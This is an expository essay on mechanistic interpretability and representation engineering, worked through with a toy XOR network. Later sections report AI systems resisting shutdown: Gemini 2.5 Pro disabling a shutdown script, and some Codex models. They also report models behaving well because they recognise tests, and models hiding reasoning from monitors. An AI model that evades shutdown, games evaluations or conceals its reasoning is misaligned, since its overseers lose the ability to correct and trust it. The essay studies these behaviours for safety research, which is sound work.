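A circuit analysis starts from a network's parts, while the global-workspace account starts from the whole. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should mostly work from the whole. They do so in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

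1. Large networks are complex systems. They have huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a few such components lack.
2. Scientists understand complex systems best through higher-level regularities. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
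4. Safety depends on edge cases, because systems often do dangerous things there.
5. So researchers should start from a network's high-level properties instead of trying to reconstruct its mechanisms from the bottom up.

The argument combines a claim about levels with a claim about length, and someone could accept either without the other.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling its returns so far "roughly nonexistent". They cite the shifting labels of BERT's neurons, DeepMind's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, and saliency maps that barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

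Saliency maps are a poor example, since Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish his work from them. The autoencoder result is a better example, because the method that performed better was an ordinary linear probe for harmful intent, which starts from a high-level concept. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who defends the field, concedes part of the point in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), where he discusses the extreme flattery that users met in OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for it. But Potts points out that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end, so a poor early record is not strong evidence about what a method can eventually do.

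### Steering with a direction

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, a name that Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Representation Engineering* (2023). Its unit of analysis is a pattern of activity across many neurons. A researcher chooses a concept such as honesty and writes two sets of prompts that differ in it, for example by asking the model to answer truthfully or to lie. The researcher then records the activations h in some layer and looks for a direction that separates the two sets. The simplest choice is the difference between the averages:

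v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

To read the concept on a new input, one calculates how far h extends along v. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of v to the layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + α·v

A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. This doesn't require knowing what the individual neurons do or how earlier layers produced h. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using such methods to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects.

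We can build a direction for "the answer is yes" in the toy network. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) give the hidden activations (1,0,0) and (1,0,1), which average (1,0,½). The other two inputs give (0,0,0) and (2,1,1), which average (1,½,½). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction v = (0,−½,0). Adding v lowers h2 by ½ and raises y by 1 on every input. If the network answers "yes" whenever y is above 0.5, adding v changes all four answers to "yes", and subtracting it changes them all to "no".

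So the direction controls the answer perfectly, but it is a poor guide to how the network computes it. The direction consists of just h2, which is active only on (1,1). A monitor reading this direction could not distinguish (0,0) from the two inputs that get a "yes", so it would be wrong on at least one of the four inputs. Steering towards "yes" also gives h2 an impossible negative value on three of the inputs.

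Steering supports the causal claim that adding v changes the answer. It nearly counts as mechanistic under the strict definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, which requires causal analysis of intermediate representations. But it doesn't explain what the network normally does to produce the answer.

### Weather, brains and the right level

The comparison with weather forecasting helps Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but their computer models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring cells. They still predict a storm from the organised behaviour of its parts, though each part is many kilometres wide. Biologists similarly explain the nerve impulse by ion channels, which are far larger than subatomic particles and far smaller than an animal.

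The comparisons therefore show only that the smallest parts are often the wrong ones to study. Mechanists can accept this because, as Williams and colleagues argue, mechanisms exist at many levels. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who advised looking for the level with the most general rules. In the 6502 chip, that level included adders and registers. Researchers have to find out which level it is in a language model.

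They also cite the finding that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn less from single components than from how they are organised. This is a fair reason for caution about ablating one component at a time, as are the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. But organisation is part of any mechanism, so discovering that one head takes over when another is ablated is a mechanistic finding about why the behaviour persists.

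Potts has a more general reply to the claim that good networks must be unintelligible. Biologists have not given up on understanding living things, Potts argues, and networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Networks are easier to experiment on, but the comparison is less convincing about explanation, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produces, and even a deterministic system may be predictable only by running it.

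### Short explanations and rare cases

The claim about length is harder to answer. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. They suggest that if someone could, the model could probably be made far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

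There are far more possible terabyte-sized files than possible paragraphs, so almost none of those files can be fully described in a paragraph. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and an explanation of a behaviour doesn't have to reproduce the weights. The rule "find what followed this word earlier and predict it again" is one sentence long and applies to text that nobody has written yet. A model that can name the capital of every country has to store the capitals, but an explanation of how it looks one up doesn't have to list them. A short explanation therefore wouldn't always let us shrink the model, because the model would still have to store the facts.

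Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about edge cases, though. Suppose the toy network's two inputs are on together in only one case in 1,000. The rule "the answer is yes if anything is on" is then correct 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone looking for the shortest rule with that accuracy would leave out h2, which has four of the network's twelve parameters and exists only to handle the rare case. If the rare case is the dangerous one, the rule is useless for safety despite its average accuracy.

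A top-down summary has the same weakness. Suppose the researcher builds the "yes" direction from examples that don't include the rare case. The average for "yes" is still (1,0,½), but the only "no" example is now (0,0), with hidden activations (0,0,0). The direction becomes (1,0,½), and reading it gives these values:

| x1 | x2 | Network's answer | Reading along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
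| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2.5 |

The monitor gives its most confident "yes" on the one input it has never seen, where the network answers "no".

Defenders of representation engineering can reply that steering may change behaviour on rare inputs even if nobody understands those inputs. In the toy network, adding either direction does raise y on (1,1). But someone still has to find the rare inputs to check that steering has the intended effect on them. The need to cover edge cases is therefore a reason to distrust any short summary, and it doesn't favour top-down ones. DeepMind's harmful-intent probe did well on unfamiliar examples, but that was an empirical result about those examples, and the choice of level didn't guarantee it.

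### Loading only the relevant detail

Perhaps nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Readers discussed this possibility in the comments on Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding networks. One commenter thought nobody could know everything about an AI system, because the system inherits so much detail from the world. A more modest goal is to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, by looking up only the relevant parts.

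The commenter doubted that this would work perfectly either. Being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it, which seems to require all the detail again. Good but imperfect arguments might still be better than cruder methods, but the commenter had become less hopeful about such arguments too, because of self-repair and because some heads, such as the negative name movers, make the correct answer less likely.

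How serious this problem is depends on how the network's parts connect. In the toy network, the output weight of 0 is enough to show that h3 never affects the output, because h3 has no other route to y. Some questions can also be answered from a network's design, without reading its weights. GPT-2 cannot use later words when it processes earlier ones, whatever it has learned, because its attention heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. Most questions about language models have no such shortcut, because the layers share a stream of activations that gives each component many routes to the output.

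Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a separate explanation for each small region of the data and never a global one. In a ReLU network, some explanations of this kind always exist. Once we know which units are active, the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For inputs between 0 and 1, the toy network has two such formulas:

- if x1 + x2 is at most 1, then y = x1 + x2
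- if x1 + x2 is at least 1, then y = 2 − x1 − x2

So y stays between 0 and 1, inclusive, for all inputs in this range. No amount of testing could establish this, because there are infinitely many such inputs. Understanding the mechanism makes it possible to rule out hidden exceptions with two lines of algebra.

A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units. For 100 units that is about 10³⁰, although a real network normally uses far fewer. Unless many patterns share structure, explaining each one separately is no better than having the weights.

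### What can be computed and proved

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard it is, in the worst case, to find the circuits that researchers want. It breaks circuit analysis into precise questions about simple layered networks. One is whether some circuit of at most k units gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. The obvious method is to try every subset of units. The toy network's hidden layer has only eight units, but each additional unit doubles the number of subsets.

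Adolfi and colleagues prove that many such questions are intractable. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Several of the problems stay hard even if we accept an approximate answer or limit some features of the network. Some less demanding problems can be solved efficiently. For example, we can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one, which gives a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs.

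These results are about worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. The results also do not favour a top-down approach. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies even simple conditions on all inputs is NP-complete, and so also hard in the worst case. Someone who wants to guarantee that a steered model never misbehaves faces this difficulty even if they never look for a circuit. In practice, researchers should not expect a general algorithm to return the smallest explanation of any network they give it.

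*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) connects understanding to proof more directly. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Running a model on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes a long calculation and requires no understanding of how the model works.

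A shorter proof can use the mechanism. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. If we can show from the weights that attention to the largest number is always strong enough to outweigh the rest, we don't have to check each list separately. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and proofs based on a more faithful understanding guaranteed higher accuracy.

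This makes the idea of explanation as compression measurable. An explanation is good if it lets us replace a long calculation with a short one with little loss. It also shows what the explanation leaves out. The weights contain small irregularities that fit no pattern, and a proof has to use the worst case for each of them. Suppose there are 100 such errors of up to 0.1 each. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total around 1, but a proof that can't rule out an unlucky combination has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues found that errors of this kind compound, and they consider this a key obstacle to proofs about larger models.

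A guarantee about accuracy is also weaker than a guarantee about edge cases. A proof that a model is right on 99 per cent of those lists allows about 168,000 mistakes and doesn't identify them.

### Can people understand the explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand the explanations of whatever matters in a network's behaviour. The explanations don't have to be short, and no one has to have found them yet.

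The principle that people can understand the important behaviour of any network is hard to refute. Researchers who fail to explain a network may simply not have thought of the right concept. They usually can't prove that no short explanation exists either, because the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent set of axioms can prove of only a limited number of files that they have no description below a certain length. Stronger evidence would come from a network whose important behaviour depends on concepts that people can't learn, even with good teaching and tools. For example, AI systems might use an explanation to predict what a network does on new inputs, while skilled people who studied the same explanation predicted no better than before. One such case would refute the principle, but the weaker claim that most important behaviour is understandable would be refuted only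 if such cases became common.

Even very small networks have been hard to explain, which is some reason to doubt that large ones will be easy. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had fully explained. The networks perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one the researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters. A substantial effort to explain one with 432 parameters had failed.

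The researchers set the demanding standard of estimating a network's accuracy from its structure instead of measuring it on examples, which is close to what Gross and colleagues did. Someone who only wanted to know roughly how the network finds the second-largest number might be satisfied much sooner. Even so, *AlgZoo* counts against the idea that size is the main obstacle. A network with 432 parameters is tiny compared with the complex systems that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, and comparing it to the weather is not useful. A top-down approach offers little help either, since the researchers already know what task the network performs. They lack an account of how its parts perform that task, including where the network goes wrong.

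### Are most neurons already legible?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire published a much more hopeful essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* when he worked at OpenAI, now argues that networks mostly group related things together, and that the field was wrong to use superposition to explain the early examples that made neurons look hopeless to interpret.

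The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A description that correctly covers pool tables is better than a list of cats, foxes and cars, but the list isn't false. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), a 30 October revision to the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

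Cammarata describes a pattern in language models that he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to Bengali. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes Cammarata's finding that the addresses decoded to words containing "pr" and that the Bengali was also related to "pr".

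Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, using the same data and the same number of parameters. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99 to 100 per cent were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated things in one neuron. If others confirm this, some of the original network's apparent complexity came from poor design and not from a general law that capable networks are opaque.

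He tentatively estimates that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. A pole is one side of a neuron, either its positive or its negative activations, so a neuron with a different job on each side can count as two poles with one main job each. He warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

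Some reports contrasted this with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that his project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023. Mowshowitz objects that the two numbers are not comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 neurons sampled at random from the model's 307,200. Chance would normally shift that result by only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the standard for "one main meaning" has changed along with the tools.

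Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning. His concern is reasonable, because people who look hard enough can find something in common between almost any set of things, as the annotators did for random directions in BERT. A 90 per cent score for neurons would mean much more if the same procedure gave low scores for random directions and untrained networks.

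Other critics doubt that much would follow even if the labels were right. According to a summary in News Room America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

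Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure concerns description, meaning what activates a neuron. Hilton's is about how a model works, which also requires knowing how the neurons affect each other. In the toy network we can label all three hidden units perfectly ("the count", "both are on" and "x1 is on") and still not know that the network computes XOR or that the third unit does nothing. We need the output weights to know that. Nanda's worry about combinations is a version of the same point. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks that together form part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

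Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's answer to the problem of numbers, which is that understanding some neurons makes it easier to understand others. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, and larger models have more specialised neurons that are easier to recognise. This is plausible, since knowing what h1 and h2 detect makes the weights 1 and −2 easy to interpret. But the 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo* had far fewer pieces to fit together, and good labels for neurons don't remove the small errors that spoil long proofs. Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that studying a network's own neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs.

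Cammarata's essay more directly challenges Hendrycks and Hiscott, who cite neurons with several unrelated meanings as one reason to avoid working from the bottom up. That reason is much weaker if most neurons have one intelligible job. He also thinks "deception" is only a useful first label for something that probably has finer structure, which researchers will have to look inside the network to find. In the toy network, for example, the "yes" direction worked for steering, but a single direction for "no" doesn't show that (0,0) and (1,1) get a "no" for different reasons.

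## What an explanation is for, and the standard it must meet

Someone who only needs to switch the network's answer can ignore the fact that one "no" direction covers two different mechanisms, but the difference matters to someone who needs to know when the network will fail. Some philosophers think all explanation depends on purpose in this way. Interpretability researchers have been arguing about their own field in similar terms since late 2025, and two of the best-known teams have changed what they work on.

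### Explanations as answers

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The question has a topic, which is the fact to be explained; a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact would count as an answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean "why Adam and not Eve?" or "why did he eat it instead of throwing it away?", and a good answer to one does not answer the other.

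"Why is y 0 on the input (1,1)?" is ambiguous in the same way. If the question is why y is 0 rather than 2, the value h1 alone would give, the answer is that h2 is active and subtracts 2. If the question is why y is 0 rather than 1, the output on (1,0), the answer is that switching on x2 adds 1 to h1 but also activates h2, which subtracts 2, so y falls by 1. An ablation also compares a run with an alternative. Setting h1 to 0 and setting it to its average use different alternatives, so they can lead to different conclusions about whether h1 matters.

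Van Fraassen concludes that explaining is something people do with accurate theories, and that a theory needs no further quality to be explanatory. He thinks context can even reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole example. In his story, a man built a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. Critics usually reply that the height is explained by the man's wish, which came before the tower.

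In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised the more general objection that van Fraassen places no real limits on the relevance relation, so almost any truth can explain almost any other. If the relevance relation is astrological influence, a true statement about the positions of the planets at John F. Kennedy's birth could qualify as an explanation of why he died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day. In the toy network, someone whose relevance relation was "always goes together with" could say that y is 0 on (1,1) because h3 equals x2. Those two values are equal whenever y is 0, but h3 has no effect on y.

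This defeats the unrestricted view but not the point about contrasts. We can let the topic and the alternatives depend on context, and still require the answer to cite something that the difference between those alternatives depends on, in Woodward's sense. Whether an answer is right then depends on the network, even though our purposes determine which question we ask. A user may be happy with a chatbot's account of why it refused a request even though the account is false.

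### Understanding as an ability

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) separates the feeling of understanding, which can mislead, from the ability to use a theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence.

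Suppose someone weakens h2's output weight from −2 to −1. A person who knows that the network counts the active inputs and then corrects the count can tell that only (1,1) will go wrong and that its output will be too high, whereas a person who has only the list of parameters must run the network to find this out. As de Regt's account implies, the owner of a language model's weights lacks this kind of ability rather than a further fact.

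Researchers can test this ability by asking people to predict the effects of changes they have not seen. The test matters because a false account can be as easy to use as a true one. For example, "check for a difference in each direction" is as easy to understand as "count and correct", but in a network that worked the first way, no change to the output weights could cause an error on (1,1) alone.

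### Full understanding or useful tasks

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant while it was still some way above zero. The team learned more once it asked what the autoencoders were useful for. They were good at suggesting hypotheses that nobody had thought of, but linear probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

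The team now starts from a goal for future AI systems, such as stopping a model from recognising that it is being tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", something it can measure on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms they have found something.

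A proxy task can itself test understanding. A simple example is predicting what an intervention will do. In a more elaborate one, some researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The second group had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search could help reveal the goal, but the exercise still measured whether people could find out something true about a model.

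Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself and not his team, gives two main reasons for aiming higher in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The first is that we often can't tell from behaviour which hypothesis is right, for example whether a model is scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims). Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

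The second reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it will stop working. Gao compares using such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

Nanda's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, and doubts that anyone can tell in advance which findings will carry over to very different ones. Gao's argument also supports seeking general knowledge more than complete knowledge. A complete account of the toy network doesn't describe the rival's hidden units, whereas the short proof that linear networks can't compute XOR applies to every linear network. Gao hopes that complete knowledge of one model can lead to general knowledge. Researchers with a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, might find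 recurring patterns in it that would help them make an interpretable GPT-2. The case for starting with complete accounts of small models depends on whether such patterns exist.

Gao also argues that ambitious work has clear measures of progress. One is to replace a unit's activations with the values that its written explanation predicts and see how much of the network's performance remains. If we explain h1 as "1 when any input is on", the predicted value on (1,1) is 1 and the output becomes −1 instead of 0. If we explain it as "the number of active inputs", the predicted value is 2 and the output doesn't change. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures that researchers can think of. He sees this as room for improvement. But a measure on which everything scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, so he accepts that researchers have to use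 weaker ones for now.

A reader of the post argues that training a model against a warning signal rewards whatever makes the signal disappear, including ways of hiding the problem. A simple detector may therefore become less reliable the more developers train against it. If they understood the mechanism more fully, they might be able to correct the problem at its source. The argument is plausible, but testing it would require a full account of a large model, which nobody has.

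The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nanda's team wants reverse engineering to remain one research direction among many, and Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible. Some critics of the pragmatic approach point out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda's team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, but thinks interpretability researchers already favour it too much. That disagreement is about how to divide researchers' time, which philosophy can't settle.

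On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change in priorities. It had mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team is also studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction, which brings it closer to the pluralism about decompositions that Williams and colleagues recommend.

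Lindsey's reasons are about urgency and would still apply if full decomposition were possible. Researchers need to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyber attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. They may also soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

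This last reason complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the simplest methods, but it becomes less useful as models do more of their reasoning internally. That strengthens the case for examining activations, though not necessarily for explaining all of them, since a monitor could be a linear probe.

### What steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed

Nanda's main example is an experiment by Lindsey's team on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. But the model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised them. More realistic tests were hard to make without a lot of work because the model could detect text written by a language model.

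The researchers therefore compared the model's activations on prompts that meant roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted the difference from the model's activations while it took the tests. This raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0 to about 8 per cent, and sparse autoencoders did not do better. Nanda emphasises that the researchers used the simplest kind of steering, which did not depend on reverse engineering the model in detail.

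The experiment supports the causal claim that, in the tests, changing the activations in this way makes misaligned behaviour more common. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, how that recognition affects its choices, or why training produced the connection, because subtracting a direction didn't require knowing any of this.

It is less clear whether the experiment explains the original score, because that depends on what the direction represents. If it represents only recognising a test, the model scored 0 per cent partly because it recognised the tests. But prompts that announce a test may also evoke caution or an effort to act ethically. Subtracting the direction would then remove some of that caution or effort too, and could make a model misbehave even if it would have behaved well in ordinary use. Nanda's team doubts that this happened here but thinks it is important to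 check. The direction might also represent "this scenario is fictional", which is a different belief from "someone is testing me".

The toy network shows how a direction from one pair of inputs can mislead. The inputs (1,1) and (1,0) differ only in x2, and their hidden activations are (2,1,1) and (1,0,1). The difference, (1,1,0), seems to represent "x2 is on". On the input (0,1), the hidden activations are (1,0,0), and subtracting the direction gives (0,−1,0), so y becomes 2. If we switched x2 off in the input instead, y would be 0. The subtraction has a large effect, but it produces an output that the network doesn't give on any of its four inputs.

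Two further experiments would help distinguish between the interpretations of the Sonnet result. The first is to subtract the same direction during ordinary conversations in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. This should have little effect if the direction represents only test recognition, but should make the model behave worse if it represents caution. The second is to make the tests more realistic without editing the activations. If recognition caused the good behaviour, misbehaviour should rise as recognition falls. Comparing the direction with random ones would also be useful, but only to rule out that any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

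The 8 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often engage in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluation is testing for). These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Part of the gap seems to come from what the models think a test is measuring. The study covered different models and a different behaviour, but it shows that recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better.

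To decide whether to trust a score of 0 per cent, Anthropic's researchers needed part of an explanation: they had to know what the direction represents, as well as what steering with it does. The effect of steering would have been enough if they had only wanted examples of misbehaviour to study.

### Different purposes, different evidence

The standard for an account should therefore depend on what someone will do with it.

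| Purpose | Account needed | Evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | An accurate description of activations that accompany the behaviour | Few misses and false alarms on new and deliberately difficult cases, checked again after each change to the model |
| Finding the cause of an incident | A causal account of that incident, at whatever level the cause lies | Changing the suspected cause prevents the behaviour in reruns, and tests count against the rival causes |
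| Editing behaviour | A causal account of what the edit changes | The intended change on new inputs, with few side effects and better results than simpler edits |
| Assurance that a behaviour is absent | An account complete enough to cover every route to the behaviour, over a stated range of inputs | A proof or bound that includes the parts left unexplained |
| General science | A causal account or law with a stated scope | Correct predictions about networks that played no part in forming it |

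Monitoring demands the least of an explanation, because a monitor can work even if the network doesn't use what it reads. The unit h3 would be a perfect monitor for x1, although the network makes no use of h3. DeepMind's probe for harmful intent could likewise be a good monitor even if nothing in Gemma depends on the direction it reads. But a monitor's error rates have to be low enough for its task. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will give about 100 false alarms for each real one. The test cases also have to resemble the cases the monitor is meant to catch. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark of such cases and miss every lie the model doesn't announce.

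Causal evidence can still make a monitor more dependable. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which would gradually shrink h3 towards 0 and make the monitor fail without changing any of the network's answers. Training can't so easily remove a signal that the network relies on, though it may move the signal elsewhere. Without causal evidence, developers should retest the monitor whenever they retrain the network.

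Explaining an incident means finding its cause, which need not be inside the model. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It could disable the script that would shut it down, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied.

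This is good evidence that unclear priorities made the difference, but weaker evidence that the model had no tendency to avoid shutdown, because a clear enough order might override such a tendency. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. So the explanation may be right for Gemini and wrong for another model that does the same thing. Internal evidence becomes more important when a model doesn't write down its reasons, which Lindsey expects to happen more often.

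An explanation used for editing only has to be right about what the edit causes. To make the toy network answer "yes" on (1,1), we could set h2's output weight to 0 or add the "yes" direction. Both work on that input, but the second also changes the answer on (0,0). Only a test on the other inputs shows which edit is better, and the person making the edit doesn't need to know why the network computes XOR the way it does. The test also has to match the aim. If the aim is to delete dangerous knowledge, not just to stop the model from stating it, researchers should try to recover the knowledge after the edit.

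Assurance is much more demanding because it concerns what a model will never do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might let us block all jailbreaks systematically. At present, people can only discover them by trial. Tests can't provide assurance of this kind. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3 in 10,000. With a million similar requests a day, it could still fail up to about 300 times a day, and someone looking for a jailbreak won't choose inputs at random.

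A circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour doesn't provide assurance either, since the dangerous exception may lie in the part left out. An explanation must show a limit on what the unexplained part of the network can do, even if it doesn't cover every detail. We can do this for h3 because its output weight is 0. Nobody yet has such a limit for a behaviour as broad as deception in a large language model. Nanda therefore thinks the field has focused too narrowly on proving that a model contains no deception. If he is right that full reverse engineering is out of reach, developers should stop promising this kind of assurance, since less demanding methods can't provide it.

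An explanation meant for general science can be less complete than one meant for assurance, but it must apply to more networks. The account of induction heads leaves out some steps, yet it has helped researchers recognise similar heads in other networks. Researchers must state which models a claim covers. The finding that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve the indirect-object task differently, for example, would refute a claim about all language models but not one about GPT-2. General science can start from a descriptive regularity, which becomes an explanation when researchers show what it depends on. Knowing this also gives them reasons to expect the regularity in some networks and not in others.

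### Explanatory virtues

Even for a single purpose, researchers may have to choose between competing accounts. Two groups studied how networks solve the same algorithmic task, and reached explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with this case. They propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

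- The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, which is how probable the explanation makes the data, and precision, which is how much it rules out.
- From Thomas Kuhn come consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which here means success on new data.
- From Karl Popper and David Deutsch comes the requirement that an explanation should be falsifiable and hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust it to fit whatever turns up.
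- From Hempel comes the use of general laws.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations that already count as mechanistic. For the last of these, they give a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

"Count the active inputs and subtract 2 if both are on" passes this test as an account of the toy network's output. Changing the 2 or removing the subtraction makes it wrong on (1,1). If we add "and h3 records x1", the account becomes easy to vary, because we can drop that clause without making the account of the output less accurate.

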